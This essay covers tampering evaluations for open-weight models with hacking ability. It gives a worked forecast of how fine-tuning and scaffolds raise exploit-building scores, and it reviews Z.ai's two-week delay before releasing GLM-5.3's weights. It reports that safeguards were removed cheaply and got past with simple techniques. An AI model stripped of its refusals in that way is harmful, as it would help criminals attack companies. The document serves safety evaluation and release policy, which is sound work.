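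The developer begins by choosing a threat and an attacker. Suppose it is worried about criminals who want to break into small companies and have some programming skill, $100,000 and three months to improve a model. Security experts look at a private test of exploit-building and decide that a model scoring 50 out of 100 would seriously help these criminals. They should set this threshold before seeing any results, because once a finished model scores 51, it is tempting to find reasons to raise the threshold.

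The budget needs to cover money, time and access to data. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure tampering in several ways, including training steps, computing power and effort, which makes results hard to compare. Money and time are easier to relate to a real threat because they are what a criminal has to spend. The size of the budget makes a large difference. Anthropic estimated the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, while OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend a thousand times as much.

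Next, the testers fine-tune the model within that budget and build the best scaffold they can. Toolkits such as Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench can automate some of the work, though Casper and colleagues say none yet covers everything an attacker could try. If the testers pick the best of many versions, they should score it again on questions that weren't used to choose it.

Suppose the original model scores 31, the fine-tuned version 38, and the fine-tuned version in a good scaffold 44. The developer also expects better data and scaffolds to add 10 points a year. The time left before the model reaches the threshold is

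months left = 12 × (T − S) / g

where T is the threshold, S is the measured score and g is the expected gain per year. For the scaffolded version, this is 12 × (50 − 44) / 10 = 7.2 months.

| Version tested | Score | Months until it reaches 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | 31 | 23 |
| Fine-tuned | 38 | 14 |
| Fine-tuned, with a scaffold | 44 | 7 |

In this example, a developer that tested only the original release would think it had almost two years. Testing the modified version would cut that estimate by more than two-thirds.

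The seven-month estimate is uncertain. If the test has 500 questions, a score of 44% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the true score were 47.6%, there would still be roughly a 5% chance of measuring 44% or less, and the model would reach the threshold in less than three months. The expected gain per year matters just as much. At 5 points a year, the model would take over 14 months to reach the threshold, and at 20 points it would take less than four.

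A developer could estimate the yearly gain by retesting its release from a year ago, giving a new team the same budget that an earlier team had. If the model reached 34 then and reaches 44 now, the gain is 10 points a year. Developers that skipped tampering tests won't have the earlier figure, which is a good reason to start running them now.

Progress is uneven, though. A jump like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, or the ones that new scaffolds have produced on some tests, would exceed a six-point margin. A cautious developer would therefore leave room for a single large jump as well as gradual improvement.

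The developer may have a better source of information in its own unfinished next model. A laboratory is often working on the next version when it releases the current one, and if both use the same pretrained base, the unfinished version shows what more training can do. Testing it before releasing the current model would take few resources, and might have given Z.ai some warning in June about how capable GLM-5.2's base could become with more training.

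The developer can't withdraw the model if it reaches the threshold after release, so the original decision has to take the seven months into account. Releasing the model may be reasonable if defenders can prepare in that time, or if equally capable models will be public by then. If neither is likely, the developer should wait or change the model.

Retests are still useful after release because the developer can use the results to warn defenders and improve its forecast for the next model. In this example, the developer might retest at three and six months, and again whenever a major new scaffold appears. It could also test some real derivatives, which appear quickly. By 6 September, nine days after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, the model's Hugging Face page listed three fine-tunes and 37 quantized models.

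### Why gains may not add up

Two changes can fix the same weakness, so measuring each improvement separately and adding the gains can overstate their combined effect, though it would take less work. Suppose the original model scores 31, the scaffold alone adds 9 points, and fine-tuning alone adds 7. Adding the gains predicts a score of 47, but the measured score with both is 44. Perhaps both changes keep the model from stopping too early, which can raise its score only once. Relying on the sum would make the seven-month margin look like less than four months.

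Changes can also strengthen each other. Imagine a different model that attempts half the tasks it receives, refuses the rest, and succeeds at 40% of those it attempts. Its overall score is 20%. Here is what happens when an attacker removes its refusals, improves its skill, or does both:

- no refusals: 1.00 × 0.40 = 40%
- better skill: 0.50 × 0.60 = 30%
- both: 1.00 × 0.60 = 60%

The combined score is 60% because the improved skill now applies to every task. An evaluator who added the separate gains of 20 and 10 points would predict only 50% and underestimate the danger.

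The allowance for later progress has similar problems. A scaffold that helps ordinary models by 10 points may help a fine-tuned model less, if fine-tuning has already taught it the same habits. It could also make the fine-tuned model worse, since some models do badly in scaffolds they weren't trained for. The only reliable approach is to test the combinations of fine-tune and scaffold an attacker would probably use, and to retest them when something important changes. There are too many combinations to test them all, so evaluators should start with the strongest fine-tune and the strongest scaffold, then try a few alternatives.

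### Should the comparison be with other models?

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues argued that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond closed models and other existing technology such as web search. Suppose a developer's model scores 52 on the invented test, where the threshold is 50, and another company has already published one that scores 60. Withholding the weaker model would do little to stop criminals, and it would deprive people who have good uses for it. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, after guardrails had prevented leading American models from helping.

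OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene after publishing the weights. That reasoning is debatable, since losing control of a model could equally be a reason to care more about how dangerous it is in absolute terms.

The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose the best open model scores 38, and developers consider a release acceptable if it scores at most 3 points higher than the best one available. After four releases that each add 3 points, the best open model scores 50. Each developer added little, but together they have crossed the threshold. OpenAI warns about this in its paper and recommends considering absolute risk as well.

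An absolute threshold avoids the problem, but someone has to decide where to set it, often with poor evidence. A developer that respects a threshold is also at a disadvantage if its competitors ignore it. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that set stricter conditions for more capable models and, in some high-stakes fields, restrict weights to verified users. These standards would do more than one company's private rule, but only if developers in several countries followed them.

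A developer can use both approaches. The absolute threshold shows whether a model could cause serious harm, and the marginal comparison shows whether withholding the model would prevent any. Using a fixed date for the comparison would keep small increases from adding up unnoticed. In the example above, each developer would compare its model's score with the 38 points available at the start, so the fourth would see a rise of 12 points instead of 3.

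The comparison also has to put every model through the same tampering. Suppose a new model scores 44 after tampering, while its best open rival scores 36 as released and would score 43 after the same tampering. Comparing the tampered model with the released rival would suggest that the new model adds 8 points, when the real difference is only one point. OpenAI said it didn't have the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model. An independent institute could fine-tune these models once and share the scores with all developers, so that each developer wouldn't have to repeat the work.

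### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models give defenders and developers some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. The gap was 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

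The institute used two kinds of test. The first had 70 short tasks, ranging from some suited to a technical person with little security experience to others that need more than ten years of it. Each model got five attempts at each task. As in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

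The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Kimi K3 later completed once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model released seven months before it. AISI gives this test less weight because it used only a few simulated networks. A model that has the hacking skills for the next step might also stall on a long attack because it loses track of its plan.

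Lower cost made the open models more attractive. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though extra attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

AISI didn't fine-tune the open models or otherwise try to maximize their performance, and it thinks its results slightly underestimate their ability. The delay before somebody can download a dangerous modified model may therefore be shorter than the delay between original releases. One rough check is that GLM-5.3 came close on one exploit-building test to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about four months earlier.

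Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a broader measure and finds a longer delay than AISI did, putting GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. The two groups use different tests, and closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, so the longer estimate doesn't necessarily mean that open models are falling behind again. AISI had warned that its July result couldn't predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

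A developer deciding whether to release a model can use the delay between closed and open models to roughly forecast when competitors will release something similar. In the invented example, the modified model would reach the threshold in about seven months. If a closed model has just reached it, an open rival could plausibly do the same within 4 to 7 months, so holding back this model might delay misuse by very little. However, the delay between closed and open models partly depends on decisions like this one. If every developer releases because it expects the others to, their releases help make the forecast true.

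### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would keep the weights private for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and other customers could subscribe or pay per request. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying a model's weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

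A developer can see how people use a model by running it on its own servers before releasing the weights. Z.ai could look for requests that got past its safeguards, retrain the model and try again. Security partners could search for flaws in their own software before attackers had the weights. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

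Two weeks can also be enough for a first independent test. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot opened access through its servers. In their tests, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits. The tests were limited, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, but Moonshot had the results before its deadline for publishing the weights.

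For GLM-5.3, the main outside results all came after the weights were public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces the model | – |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | 0 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment | 20 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its analysis | 32 |
| 29 October | News coverage of tests by the security company Irregular | 62 |
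| 30 October | Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes its evaluation | 63 |

The dates for the two government assessments come from Fasano and colleagues and 日本時事新聞. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. This result would have been useful before 28 August. Z.ai's partners may have run similar tests, but outsiders can't judge unpublished results.

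Some of the later findings required only ordinary access. Anthropic's team got past GLM-5.3's safeguards using only simple techniques, which Z.ai's partners could have tried during the delay. Either the partners missed the problem, or Z.ai knew about it and published the weights anyway.

Other risks don't show up when a model runs only on its developer's servers. Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so a test of the hosted service measured a better-protected system than the one people would download. Customers also couldn't fine-tune the weights, and an attacker who knew the weights would be released in two weeks had little reason to experiment earlier on a service that kept logs. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would modify the model.

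The delay was also far too short to reveal later gains. At the example's rate of 10 points a year, two weeks of progress adds about 0.4 points, which no test of reasonable size could detect.

Z.ai had the weights, so it didn't need outside customers to test how easily someone could remove the refusals. If Anthropic's $1,200 estimate is about right, Z.ai could have run that test many times during the two weeks. Government institutes could run it too if developers lent them the weights before release, although every extra copy increases the risk of a leak.

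Another option is to let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers. Casper and colleagues say a developer doing this as a step towards open release would typically not want to restrict the training data, because the purpose is to see realistic misuse. The developer could watch what people try, measure the results and delete dangerous versions. Skilled attackers would probably wait for the weights to be released, so this would reveal more about accidental damage and casual misuse than about the worst case.

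A developer can also keep part of the model on its servers and publish the rest. This would let the developer cut off access later, but the two parts must communicate for every word the model writes, which slows it down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the withheld part, especially if it is small, and researchers don't yet know how large it must be to prevent this in a big language model.

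A fixed date is a poor way to end any form of early access. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview while selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. Even a willing software company can need more than two weeks to fix a serious flaw and get the update to its users. Z.ai could have released the weights only if it had completed a tampering evaluation and its partners had fixed the worst flaws they found. It would then have had to say in advance what result would make it keep the weights private.
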